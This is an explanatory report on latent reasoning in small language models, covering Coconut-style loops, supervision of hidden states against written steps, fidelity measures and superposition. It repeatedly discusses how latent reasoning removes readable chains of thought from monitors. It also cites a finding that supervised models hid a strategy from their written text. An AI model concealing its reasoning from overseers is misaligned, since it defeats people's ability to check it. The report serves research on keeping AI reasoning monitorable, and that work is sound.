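# Supervising latent reasoning in language models: how well hidden states can be tied to intended reasoning steps

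## What is latent reasoning, and why would anyone supervise it?

Latent reasoning is multi-step computation that a language model carries out in its internal vectors of numbers, putting only the answer into words. Most reasoning models instead write out their intermediate steps as text, sometimes thousands of tokens, before answering. Since 2023, researchers have trained small models to skip the written steps, and several groups have also tried to make each internal vector represent a particular step of a worked solution. This is supervision in the machine-learning sense, where training penalises the model's distance from a target. It is also relevant to supervision in the everyday sense, because people who oversee AI systems would like to know how a model reached its answer.

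### Hidden states, words and written steps

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector for each token (the token's embedding) and sends these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a new vector at each token position, and these vectors are the hidden states. For predicting what comes next, the one that matters is the last layer's hidden state at the last position, $h_t$. The language-model head, a large matrix $W$ with one row per token in the vocabulary, converts it into probabilities:

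$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W h_t)$$

where softmax rescales a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again.

One run passes through a fixed number of layers, so only so many dependent operations fit into it. Explicit chain of thought gets around this limit: the model writes an intermediate result down, and the result becomes part of the input to the next run. Take a word problem that Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, use as an illustration. Carmen needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and over a weekend she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. How much time did she spend? The worked solution has three written steps:

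- $S_1$: 10 × 3 = 30
- $S_2$: 5 × 8 = 40
- $S_3$: 30 + 40 = 70

A model with explicit chain of thought prints these equations and then the answer, 70. When it computes the final sum, the 30 and the 40 are already in its input as text.

### The latent loop

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, took the words out of this cycle. Their method, Coconut (for "chain of continuous thought"), would handle Carmen's puzzles like this:

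1. The model processes the question and a marker that opens latent mode. The last hidden state at the last position becomes the first latent state, $c_1$.
2. The model skips the head and picks no token. It takes $c_1$ itself as the next input vector, in the slot where a word's embedding would normally go.
3. Another run through all the layers produces $c_2$, which goes in after $c_1$, and so on for a fixed number of rounds.
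4. A closing marker switches the head back on, and the model writes "70".

In notation close to that of Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, with $F$ for a full run through the layers and $E(x)$ for the embeddings of the question, each round computes

$$h_{t+1} = F(E(x), c_1, \dots, c_t)$$

and the new latent state $c_{t+1}$ is either $h_{t+1}$ itself or a transformed version of it. (CODI, a later method with the same loop, puts a small two-layer network between output and input.) Hao and colleagues also tried training a classifier to decide when the loop should stop. It worked about as well as a fixed count, so they kept the fixed count for simplicity.

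For arithmetic, that count is six vectors, two for each of three written steps. Carmen's problem has exactly three steps, so $c_1$ and $c_2$ replace $S_1$, $c_3$ and $c_4$ replace $S_2$, and $c_5$ and $c_6$ replace $S_3$. $L_t$ denotes the latent state, whether one vector or a small group, that replaces written step $S_t$. Nothing in the loop itself guarantees that $L_1$ has anything to do with 10 × 3 = 30.

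The loop adds depth. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers. Producing six latent states and then the answer takes seven runs of the model, so the longest path from question to answer goes through 84 layers instead of 12. Explicit chain of thought adds depth in the same way, but the computation has to pass through a single token at every step.

### Single-pass answers and repeated layers

The simplest alternative is no chain of thought. The model trains on pairs of questions and answers and produces "70" in one pass. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (Deng, Prasad and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this single-pass model from two others. An explicit model learns to produce the steps and then the answer. An implicit model is trained on the steps but does not write them at test time.

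*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compares output formats for a problem of this type. The explicit model prints two equations and the answer, while the latent and single-pass models both print only the sentence with the answer. Because those two outputs look the same, a correct "70" is no evidence that the latent states contributed to the answer.

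Recurrent depth is a different idea that often goes under the same name. Here the model sends its hidden states through the same block of layers several times before the head produces a token. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, write a model with $t$ loops as

$$F^{(t)} = \text{head} \circ \underbrace{M \circ \cdots \circ M}_{t \text{ times}} \circ \text{emb}$$

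where emb looks up the embeddings and $M$ is the whole stack of layers. The sequence does not get any longer. The loop reworks the hidden states at positions that already exist, whereas each round of the Coconut loop adds a new position, to which all later positions can attend. A recurrent-depth model can also still write out a chain of thought, with several loops behind every token of it. And its training need not involve worked solutions: Zhu and colleagues score ordinary next-token prediction after each loop, so no loop has a written step such as $S_2$ as its target. The methods that try to tie hidden states to written steps nearly all use the Coconut kind of loop.

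### What the loop saves, and what it hides

The first motive is to reduce computation. Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 in all three modes and timed each on an Nvidia A100 chip. The token counts include the latent vectors.

| Task | Mode | Accuracy | Tokens generated | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school arithmetic | Single pass | 16.5% | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| | Explicit chain of thought | 42.9% | 25.0 | 0.26 |
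| | Coconut | 34.1% | 8.2 | 0.09 |
| ProsQA (category logic) | Single pass | 76.7% | 8.2 | 0.08 |
| | Explicit chain of thought | 77.5% | 49.4 | 0.47 |
| | Coconut | 97.0% | 14.2 | 0.15 |

On arithmetic, Coconut is nearly three times as fast as written reasoning but about 9 points less accurate. Saving a sixth of a second on a toy problem matters little, but the same relative speedup would matter a good deal for models that produce thousands of reasoning tokens per query. The head itself also takes a lot of computation. *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a lightweight projector while the model reasons, partly to avoid multiplying by a vocabulary-sized matrix at every step.

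The second motive is bandwidth. A choice among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens carries at most 16 bits, while a hidden state consists of 768 numbers. Hao and colleagues argue that the model spends about the same computation on every token in a written chain, although most serve fluency and contribute little to the reasoning, and a few require difficult planning. A vector that doesn't have to be converted into a word could in principle hold several candidate next steps at once. Hao and colleagues interpret the 97.0% score on ProsQA as a sign that the model searches several paths in parallel. Dilgren and Wiegreffe reproduced the high score but, like Cui and colleagues, dispute this explanation.

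However, the latent loop replaces the written scratchpad with a list of vectors that no one can read directly. Overseers value readable reasoning because a person or a monitoring model can check it for signs of misbehaviour before the answer takes effect. Ferreira and colleagues describe this as often reasonably successful, even though a written chain may not accurately reflect the computation behind it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* points out that developers adopted the scratchpad to make models more capable, and that its usefulness for safety was a coincidence.

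Supervising the latent states is an attempt to recover some of the readability of written reasoning while keeping the efficiency of latent reasoning. If training could make $L_1$ carry "10 × 3 = 30", and a decoder could turn $L_1$ back into those symbols, an overseer could again read something like a written chain on demand. Some guidance from written solutions also seems necessary for latent reasoning to work well. When Hao and colleagues trained the loop without first phasing out the written steps gradually, it did no better than a model that answers in a single pass. However, guidance that raises accuracy does not necessarily leave the intended steps in the vectors, and even when a step can be decoded from a vector, the answer may not depend on that vector.

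### The two datasets

Almost all the evidence comes from two sets of problems. Unusually, every problem in both sets comes with a short solution already divided into steps, which makes the research possible.

GSM8K-Aug is the arithmetic set. It extends GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with about 7,000 training examples. Deng and colleagues found that too few for their method, so they had GPT-4 generate 400,000 more in the same format and kept 378,000 after cleaning. Later papers count 385,620 training problems. Most latent-reasoning work uses a version whose solutions contain only a chain of equations, like the three for Carmen's puzzles (her problem is in the test split). Ferreira and colleagues note that keeping the words in the solutions lowers accuracy. The test set is GSM8K's own, with 1,319 problems.

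The equations are convenient but imperfect targets. Dilgren and Wiegreffe had to drop 125 of the 1,319 test problems from some experiments because the last equation's result did not match the correct answer. Many problems also have more than one valid solution. Using a companion dataset, they collected between one and ten solutions per problem, with a median of five. For example, Carmen's sudokus could come first, which would swap $S_1$ and $S_2$ and change what "the intended first step" means.

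ProsQA, which Hao and colleagues built for the Coconut paper, is a set of logic problems that use invented words. Each problem lists statements such as "Every terpus is a brimpus" and ends with a question such as "Is Tom a lempus or scrompus?" The statements form a directed graph, and the solution is a path through it, such as "Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus, every brimpus is a lempus." The problems are built so that a path connects the entity to the right category but not to the wrong one. The average graph has 23 nodes and 36 links, with a shortest path of 3.8 links, so most of the statements are distractors. There are 17,886 training problems and 500 test problems. Guessing between the two options gets about 50%, so the single-pass model's 76.7% is less impressive than it looks.

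### How large the models are

Research on latent reasoning uses small models. The standard choice is GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and several recent studies, including *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026), still train Coconut on it. The usual second choice is Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. Ferreira and colleagues used it for arithmetic because it was the largest base model for which the developers of both CODI and SIM-CoT, a method that gives each latent state its own written step as a target, had released trained versions. *SIM-CoT* (2025) covers Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Published studies go up to about that size, and *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes models "up to 8B" as large-scale for this field.

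Coconut's gains shrink towards the top of that range. On arithmetic it beat the single-pass baseline by 17.6 points with GPT-2, by 5.7 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama (26.0% to 31.7%) and by 1.4 points with an 8-billion one (42.2% to 43.6%). The GPT-2 and Llama results aren't directly comparable, because the Llama runs used one vector per step instead of two and trained for fewer epochs. Hao and colleagues suspect that larger models are harder to move away from language because they have had so much training on it. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) reports that Coconut and a related method, CoLaR, improve from 1 to 3 billion parameters and then level off at 8 billion, though it promotes a rival approach that uses discrete symbols.

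Published recurrent-depth models aren't much bigger. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained one with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens. Zhu and colleagues' looped models are smaller, at 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, but were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. The models in *Looping Beyond Twice* (October 2026) still had only about 100 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Part of the reason may be the extra compute and memory that looping requires. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains that every extra loop adds another full pass through the shared layers, and that in standard implementations the memory for cached attention data also grows with the number of loops.

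The possible exception is OpenAI's Astra. At the start of September 2026, The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes the resulting worry that the new architecture could make the model's reasoning harder to monitor. If the report is right, a commercial model that is presumably far larger than 8 billion parameters now uses some form of latent reasoning. But this is press reporting, not a published design, and repeating layers differs from training latent states with written steps as targets. The largest model with published evidence for that kind of training still appears to have 8 billion parameters.

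## What does it mean for a hidden state to match an intended reasoning step?

Researchers have no agreed measure of this match, and their existing measures assess different things. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, estimate how much a latent state $L_t$ reveals about its written step $S_t$. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, ask whether the latent states drive the final answer. *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?* (2026) defines fidelity by whether the latent states preserve the question's constraints. *When Shallow Wins* (2026) looks for layers where a model's activations shift sharply and compares them with the number of steps the problem should need. Moving that paper's thresholds by 0.05 changes the share of cases it classifies as faithful from 18% to 26%. The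 paper calls this robust, but the change is large relative to the share itself.

A model could do well on any one of these measures and badly on the others. This report uses "latent supervision fidelity", which does not appear to be a standard term, to mean how closely the latent states correspond in content, position and use to the written steps they were meant to represent.

### Five relations under one word

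In Carmen's puzzle problem, the written steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The claim that $L_1$ "matches" the crossword step could mean any of the following.

| Relation | What has to be true | In Carmen's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Low training loss | The training penalty on $L_t$ is small | $L_1$ lies close to a target vector computed from "10 × 3 = 30" |
| Decodability | A probe or decoder can recover $S_t$ from a latent state | "10 × 3 = 30" comes out of one of the states |
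| Position | Each step comes out of its own state, in order | 30 comes out of $L_1$, 40 out of $L_2$, 70 out of $L_3$ |
| Causal use | Changing $L_t$ changes the answer | Overwriting $L_1$ disturbs the 70 |
| Correct response to changes | State and answer both change as they should when the problem changes | With 5 crosswords, $L_1$ yields 50 and the model answers 90 |

Each of these can hold while the one below it fails.

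A low loss may not establish which equation a latent state represents. One target that Chen and colleagues test is the average of the embeddings of a step's tokens. An average ignores order, so "30 + 40 = 70" and "70 + 40 = 30" have the same one, and a latent state could match that average exactly without distinguishing between them. To check this target, Chen and colleagues trained a model to answer from the correct averages alone. Its accuracy peaked at 41.2%, slightly below the 43.1% of a model that writes out its own steps and sometimes gets them wrong. This is a poor result because the last equation ends in the correct answer for about nine in ten test problems, so a model that could read the equations from the averages would mostly have had to copy a number.

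A decoder might recover all three equations but find the sudoku equation in $L_1$ and the crossword equation in $L_2$. The arithmetic would be correct, but an overseer who checked $L_1$ for the crossword time would be looking at the wrong quantity. The decoder could also find all three equations in $L_1$, leaving $L_2$ and $L_3$ with no obvious function.

Even if the states decode to 30, 40 and 70 in the right order, the model may still compute its answer from the question alone, because the final run attends to the question as well as to the latent states. *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?* points out that an output can therefore look plausible even when the latent states have lost part of the problem. In practice, a fine-tuned GPT-2 in *The Illusion of Superposition?* scored 99.0% on ProsQA both with and without its latent states.

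Causal use also doesn't establish that a state matches the intended step. If overwriting $L_1$ changes the answer from 70 to 65, the answer depends on something in $L_1$, but not necessarily on the crossword time. $L_1$ could encode a guess, learned in training, that weekend-puzzle problems come out at about 70. If the problem gave Carmen 5 crosswords instead, neither that guess nor the answer would change. Overwriting a state can also disrupt the model's output simply because the new vector is unlike any that occurred in training.

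The reverse implications also fail. A single-pass model that has learned to compute 10 times the number of crosswords plus 5 times the number of sudokus will answer 90 after the edit, even though it has no latent states. A latent model could produce the 50 in $L_1$ and the 90 in the answer through separate computations on the question, so that both change correctly but neither affects the other. Jin and colleagues therefore treat following the edit as necessary for faithful reasoning but not proof of it, and they also overwrite latent states to see whether the answer changes.

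### Is the written step the right target?

So far the written step has served as the standard. Chen and colleagues are frank that this is an assumption. Latent states have "no observable ground truth", and they posit that $S_t$ points in roughly the right direction. They then define the quality of a latent state as the mutual information between the two:

$$I(L_t; S_t) = H(S_t) - H(S_t \mid L_t)$$

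Here $H(S_t)$ is the uncertainty about the written step before the latent state is known, and $H(S_t \mid L_t)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A state scores higher under this formula the more it reveals about $S_t$, whether or not $S_t$ is a good description of how to solve the problem. $S_t$ might not be a good description for at least four reasons.

A model can solve the problem correctly without following the intended steps. Carmen's time can also be worked out by pairing each crossword with a sudoku. Each pair takes 15 minutes, so three pairs take 45, and the five leftover sudokus take 25, for a total of 70. A model that reasoned this way would be correct but would fail any test that looks for the intended intermediate values, 30 and 40. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's median of five solutions per problem suggests that arithmetic problems can usually be solved in more than one way.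 Graph problems can also have multiple solution paths. Jin and colleagues tried to edit 500 ProsQA problems so that removing or redirecting one link would switch the correct answer, but had to leave out 95 because redundant paths prevented this.

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, provide a rare direct test of how much it matters which valid step serves as the target. They trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on part of ProsQA. In the usual procedure, stage $i$ of training has the model produce $i$ latent states and then predict the $i$-th node on the written path. In their variant, the model instead predicted a random node exactly $i$ links from the start, whether or not it led to the answer. Both versions reached near-perfect accuracy, and their latent states resembled the graph's nodes in similar ways. So training on the written step had little advantage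 over training on a random node at the right distance. This is evidence against the idea that a model needs the exact written path to learn the task, though the result probably doesn't carry over to arithmetic, where a random product of two numbers in the question is usually useless.

Written steps also leave things out. "10 × 3 = 30" records a multiplication, but not the decision to multiply, the fact that the result is minutes spent on crosswords, or the fact that the sudokus are still to come. The model can get some of this from the question, but a useful $L_1$ may well carry part of it. Training that gradually replaces written steps encourages this because, as Chen and colleagues describe it, the latent states so far must contain enough to predict the *next* written step. An $L_1$ that contained only $S_1$ would match it perfectly but might be a worse state to reason from.

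Then there is difficulty. 10 × 3 is a fact from the times table and 385 × 47 is not, but a scheme with two vectors per written step gives both the same amount of computation. The recurrent-depth models of Zhu, Wang and colleagues learn how much to spend. After each loop $t$, a small exit gate outputs a probability $\lambda_t$ of stopping there, so before the last permitted loop the chance of stopping at exactly loop $t$ is

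$$p(t) = \lambda_t \prod_{j<t} (1 - \lambda_j)$$

and the model stops once the accumulated probability passes a chosen threshold. In a later phase of training, the gate learns from whether one more loop would still have noticeably reduced the prediction error. A model like this has no reason to spend one loop per written step. It also makes the count of written steps look like a crude yardstick for how much computation a problem needs, which is how *When Shallow Wins* uses it.

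### When the text misreports the computation

The remaining problem is faithfulness, which was already a concern for explicit chains of thought. A written chain is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. It would be unfaithful if, for example, the model settled on 70 in a single pass and then wrote three correct equations that lead there. Jin and colleagues trace this concern to two 2023 papers, one by Turpin and colleagues and the other by Lanham and colleagues.

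*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Skaf and colleagues in which models whose training also supervised the reasoning process internalised a strategy while concealing it from the text. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that changes in hidden states, rather than the written trace, should be the default explanation of how language models reason, except in settings that require explicit reasoning, such as symbolic execution or inspectable plans for using tools. It would accept as counterevidence experiments with equal compute in which edits to the text change answers more than comparable edits to the hidden states.

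Jin and colleagues treat faithfulness in latent reasoning as a causal question because there is no written rationale to compare. Supervising the latent states reintroduces a rationale as a training target, which creates two possible gaps instead of one. The latent state may differ from the written step, and the written step may differ from how the model gets its answer. In GSM8K-Aug, the second gap exists before training because GPT-4, not the small models trained on the data, generated nearly all of the solutions. The hope is that supervision will teach the small model to reach its answer by the solution's steps, but this can work only if the answer depends on the supervised states. Otherwise, the decoder produces a correct derivation that doesn't explain how the model got its answer.

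### The capacity argument

The bandwidth motive for latent reasoning also leads to an objection to one state per step: it wastes most of the vector. Chen and colleagues give the argument in terms of bits. A text of $N$ tokens from a vocabulary $V$ can carry at most

$$N \log_2 |V| \text{ bits,}$$

while a vector with $d$ dimensions, each of which reliably stores $B$ bits, has room for $dB$. The numbers for GPT-2 are lopsided:

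- With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each token carries at most 15.6 bits. "10 × 3 = 30" takes about five tokens, so at most 78 bits, and Carmen's whole solution takes about fifteen tokens, or 234 bits.
- With $d = 768$ and 16-bit numbers, one vector has room for 768 × 16 = 12,288 bits. This is equivalent to roughly 790 tokens.
- Even if only one bit per dimension is reliable, the vector has room for 768 bits. This is about 49 tokens, or Carmen's solution three times over.

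*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) tested how many of those bits a model can use. It froze a language model and, for one text at a time, optimised a single input vector until the model could reproduce the text from it. Pythia-160M, which is close to the smallest GPT-2 in size, reproduced 80 tokens of a book and 65 tokens of random words. The vector supplied about 380 to 500 bits, measured as the drop in the model's uncertainty about the text. That is far below 12,288, but around five times the most the crossword equation could need. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters reproduced 1,568 tokens.

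Some methods already try to use the spare room in a latent state. *SuperThoughts* (2026) compresses each pair of consecutive tokens in a written chain into one latent state. In *Latent Reasoning in LLMs as a Vocabulary-Space Superposition*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2025) build each latent state as an average of token embeddings, weighted by the model's own token probabilities. On grade-school arithmetic, they report matching the accuracy of explicit reasoning with chains up to four times shorter. They also claim that their states both compress a single line of reasoning and hold several lines at once.

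The bit counts need careful interpretation, though. Text is predictable, so written steps carry much less than the maximum, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The basic Coconut loop is also deterministic. The same question always produces the same latent states, so the states add no information, in the technical sense, for anyone who knows the question and the model. They can still provide intermediate results, which capacity in bits doesn't measure. For example, the 30 is implicit in "10 minutes" and "3 crosswords", and a good latent state makes it available for the next operation.

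### Several candidate steps in one state

The most developed proposal for using a hidden state's extra capacity is superposition. *The Illusion of Superposition?* defines it as a hidden state that encodes a distribution over several candidate continuations, where a written token has to commit to one. A superposed state holds alternatives for the same next step, unlike a compressed state, which holds consecutive steps such as 10 × 3 = 30 *and then* 5 × 8 = 40.

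Zhu, Hao and colleagues proved that this can work for graph search of the kind that ProsQA requires. Write $R_t$ for the set of all nodes within $t$ links of the start, and $u_v$ for the embedding of node $v$. In their construction, the latent state after $t$ rounds is

$$c_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|R_t|}} \sum_{v \in R_t} u_v$$

or in words, the sum of everything reachable so far, scaled to length one. Suppose that Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus, every terpus is also a yumpus, and every brimpus is a lempus. Then the search goes like this:

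- $c_0$ is the embedding of Tom.
- $c_1$ is (Tom + terpus) / √2.
- $c_2$ is (Tom + terpus + brimpus + yumpus) / 2. Both branches are in it.
- $c_3$ adds lempus and divides by √5.

To answer "Is Tom a lempus or a scrompus?", the model compares $c_3$ with both candidates. Lempus gets a score of 1/√5, about 0.45, and scrompus gets zero.

Two transformer layers can carry out a round. The first layer copies the two ends of every link to the token that marks the link. In the second, the current state attends to the links whose starting node is already in the sum and adds the nodes at their far ends. A filter then removes nodes with negligible weight and evens out the weights of the rest. The number of rounds needed is about the graph's diameter, the greatest distance between any two connected nodes. The best known result for a fixed-depth model with a written chain of thought needs on the order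 of $n^2$ steps for $n$ nodes.

The comparison is with the best *known* written method. Nobody has shown that a written chain can't do better, and Zhu, Hao and colleagues list that proof as future work. Xu and Sato (2025) also conclude, in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, that latent reasoning allows more efficient parallel computation than written steps, which have to come one after another.

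The construction also requires node embeddings to be exactly perpendicular, because otherwise the terms of the sum would interfere with one another. The vectors therefore need at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has entries. GPT-2's vectors have far fewer, but Zhu, Hao and colleagues expect nearly perpendicular embeddings to be good enough in practice.

If superposition occurs, it complicates the idea of a match. The written solution has "brimpus" at the second step, but $c_2$ contains brimpus and yumpus with equal weight. A training loss that pulled $c_2$ towards brimpus alone would improve the match but destroy the parallel search. A milder version of this problem could arise in arithmetic. Carmen's two products don't depend on each other, so $L_1$ could hold both the 30 and the 40, and $L_2$ could already hold the 70. That reasoning would be sound and take fewer rounds, but it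 would fail the position test.

*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a trade-off between exploration and precision. In its account, a written token commits to one path, which allows exact computation but risks an early mistake, while a latent state keeps several paths open but accumulates noise from step to step. This would fit Hao and colleagues' results, where Coconut beat written reasoning on ProsQA and lost to it on arithmetic, though other explanations would fit them too.

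### What capacity leaves open

The capacity argument shows that a hidden state has room for a reasoning step, but it isn't evidence that training has put one there. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this about their own bound, noting that the extra dimensions may carry useful computation, but also noise, spurious correlations or representations that have drifted away from language.

Even text that comes out of a vector perfectly may not be in it in any useful sense. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, revisited the experiment of Kuratov and colleagues and found that its success criterion was too generous. That criterion supplies the correct preceding tokens at every position and asks only for the next one. With 1,568 tokens in one Llama 3.1 8B vector, accuracy by this criterion was 99.96%, but it averaged only about 40% when the model had to continue from its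 own output, because a single early error derails everything after it. (Written steps are exposed to a similar problem. A decoder that receives "10 × 3 =" can supply the 30 without any help from the latent state.)

Tarasov and colleagues then added one token at a time until the model could no longer reproduce the text perfectly. The vector still encoded about 1,440 tokens on average. But when they placed such a vector in front of the text it encoded, the model did consistently worse on multiple-choice questions, and its performance collapsed almost entirely when it had to generate answers. Blocking the vector's interactions in the early layers restored the model's abilities. They interpret this as "brittle steering", in which the vector pushes the model to produce the right tokens without storing their content in a form the model can use for anything else.

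The result shows that even when the decoder recovers a step perfectly, the model may not be able to reason with it. Supervised latent states may not be brittle in this way, because these vectors were optimised separately for each text with the model frozen, whereas a latent reasoner produces its own states and trains along with them.

The case for superposition is also incomplete, because a construction proves that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training finds them. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) analyses how training could produce them, but in a simplified two-layer transformer on the graph task. *The Illusion of Superposition?* found signs of superposition only in small models trained from scratch, where the width of the embeddings mattered more than the number of layers. Nearly all supervised latent reasoners instead start from a pretrained language model, which has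 already learned to commit to a single token in its last layers.

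## Do the intended steps emerge when only answers or later text are supervised?

The simplest way to train latent states would be to ignore the written steps and train the whole chain using only the error on the final answer, but this did not produce multi-step reasoning when Chen and colleagues tested it. The approach had seemed plausible because the loop gives the model extra depth, and they cite earlier work in which transformers learned multi-step reasoning from questions and answers alone, given enough data. Coconut and CODI, two of the standard latent reasoning methods, both use written solutions to avoid this failure, but neither trains a latent state to represent a particular step.

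### Training on the answer alone

Under outcome supervision, the loss depends only on the probability that the model gives to the correct answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OS}} = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|y|}\log p(y_i \mid x, L, y_{<i})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $L$ the latent states and $y$ the answer, which has $|y|$ tokens. For Carmen's puzzles, the loss depends only on the probability of "70". Latent states that give "70" the same probability have the same loss, whether they contain the 30 and the 40 or nothing.

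Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2 this way on GSM8K-Aug, with six latent states. They started from a copy already trained for 11 epochs (passes through the data) on written solutions, which gave the model a good opportunity to transfer that skill. They also ran the comparison on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and on ProntoQA, a set of true-or-false logic questions similar to ProsQA but with fewer distracting branches.

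| Training | Arithmetic, GPT-2 | Arithmetic, Llama 1B | ProntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, no latent states | 18.7% | 33.0% | 78.6% |
| Answers only, latent states | 18.3% | 33.8% | 78.6% |
| Written steps | 43.1% | 60.2% | 80.8% |

The 18.3% comes from the better of two versions; the other reached 9.8%. A version that added the latent states a few at a time peaked at 18.7%, the same score as the model without latent states.

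The arithmetic results are convincing, but ProntoQA is a weak test here, because even written steps added only about two points. Hao and colleagues got 98.8% with written reasoning on the same dataset. In their answer-only run, latent states lowered accuracy from 93.8% with a single pass to 52.4%, which is about what guessing gives.

### Fading gradients and drifting states

Chen and colleagues offer two diagnoses. The first concerns the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if a quantity changed slightly, and which training uses to decide how to update the model. For each latent position $t$ they recorded its size:

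$$\mathcal{G}(t) = \left\| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{OS}}}{\partial L_t} \right\|_2$$

The gradient was concentrated on $L_1$ and much weaker from $L_2$ to $L_6$. The loss on held-out problems fell early in training, then leveled off and eventually rose. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model learned a shortcut in which it relied on the first latent state or so and never learned to spread the computation over the rest.

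This is plausible, but the measurement doesn't quite establish it. Every later state depends on $L_1$, so the gradient at $L_1$ includes that state's effects through $L_2$ to $L_6$ as well as its direct effect on the answer. A model that used all six states properly could therefore also have its largest gradient at $L_1$.

The second diagnosis is that the latent states drift during training. Chen and colleagues averaged the last-layer hidden states of the latent positions at successive points in training and plotted the averages alongside the embeddings of written solutions. They used principal component analysis, which projects vectors with hundreds of dimensions onto the few directions in which they vary most. As training progressed, the latent states moved away from the embeddings of written solutions. They think this happens because the answer loss constrains the intermediate states only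 indirectly, so nothing keeps these states close to representations the model can already use.

The plot shows that drift accompanies the failure, not that it causes it. A useful latent state also doesn't have to resemble a word.

### Coconut's staged curriculum

Coconut's solution is to remove the written steps gradually. At stage $k$, latent states replace the first $k$ steps, and the model learns to produce the text that remains. Chen and colleagues write the loss as

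$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stage-}k} = -\sum_{j=k+1}^{T} \log p(S_j \mid L_1, \dots, L_k, S_{k+1}, \dots, S_{j-1})$$

where $T$ is the number of written steps. The question is also part of the input, and the final answer also counts towards the loss. For Carmen's puzzles, the stages look like this:

| Stage | Input after the question | Text that the model learns to produce |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70, answer 70 |
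| 1 | $L_1$ | 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70, answer 70 |
| 2 | $L_1$, $L_2$ | 30 + 40 = 70, answer 70 |
| 3 | $L_1$, $L_2$, $L_3$ | answer 70 |

From stage 1 onwards, the loss no longer includes the equation 10 × 3 = 30. The model still needs the 30 to write the third equation. $L_1$ would be a convenient place to store it, but the model could also easily recompute 10 × 3 from the question later.

*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* describes stage $k$ as learning to compress the first $k$ steps into a latent state that predicts the rest. Such compression can achieve a low loss, but the loss doesn't require it. Hao and colleagues stress that their objective encourages a latent state to help predict later reasoning, not to compress the step it replaces. They consider this an advantage, because the model may find better representations than human language.

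By stage 3, the loss for Carmen's problem is exactly the outcome loss that failed above. Answer-only training now works, and the only difference is that it starts from the weights produced by the earlier stages. On arithmetic, Hao and colleagues train for 6 epochs on full written solutions and 3 on each of three stages, then remove any remaining written steps and continue to epoch 50. The model therefore spends about 35 of the 50 epochs on the outcome loss, with no written steps to predict, although the best checkpoint may come from early in that stretch.

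The training schedule varies between studies. For logic problems, Hao and colleagues train in six stages of five epochs each, adding one latent state per stage. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) uses the same six stages for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but only one epoch per stage, on the grounds that stronger models learn the new format faster.

With the curriculum and one vector per step, Chen and colleagues reached 31.2% on arithmetic, 12.5 points above answer-only training and 11.9 below written reasoning. On ProntoQA, the curriculum raised accuracy from 78.6% to 97.4%. The later text evidently makes a big difference, but control experiments by Hao and colleagues give some reason to doubt that it does so by putting the removed steps into the latent states. They trained models with and without the curriculum, and between question and answer they placed either nothing, copies of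 a fixed "pause" token that carries no intermediate result, or real latent states.

| Between question and answer | Arithmetic, answers only | Arithmetic, curriculum | ProsQA, answers only | ProsQA, curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.5% | 21.6% | 76.7% | 95.5% |
| Pause tokens | 16.4% | 24.1% | 75.9% | 96.6% |
| Latent states | 14.4% | 34.1% | 76.1% | 97.0% |

On ProsQA, the curriculum produces nearly the whole gain even without latent states to replace the removed steps, so whatever the model learns from the later text must become part of its ordinary single-pass computation. On arithmetic, latent states add 10 points over pause tokens, so feeding hidden states back into the model does help there, but only in combination with the curriculum.

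### Why the optimizer needs a reset

Hao and colleagues reset the optimizer whenever the stage changes, a practice they took from earlier work on removing written steps. When Chen and colleagues left out the reset, the best accuracy fell from 31.2% to 24.7%, losing about half of the curriculum's gain over answer-only training.

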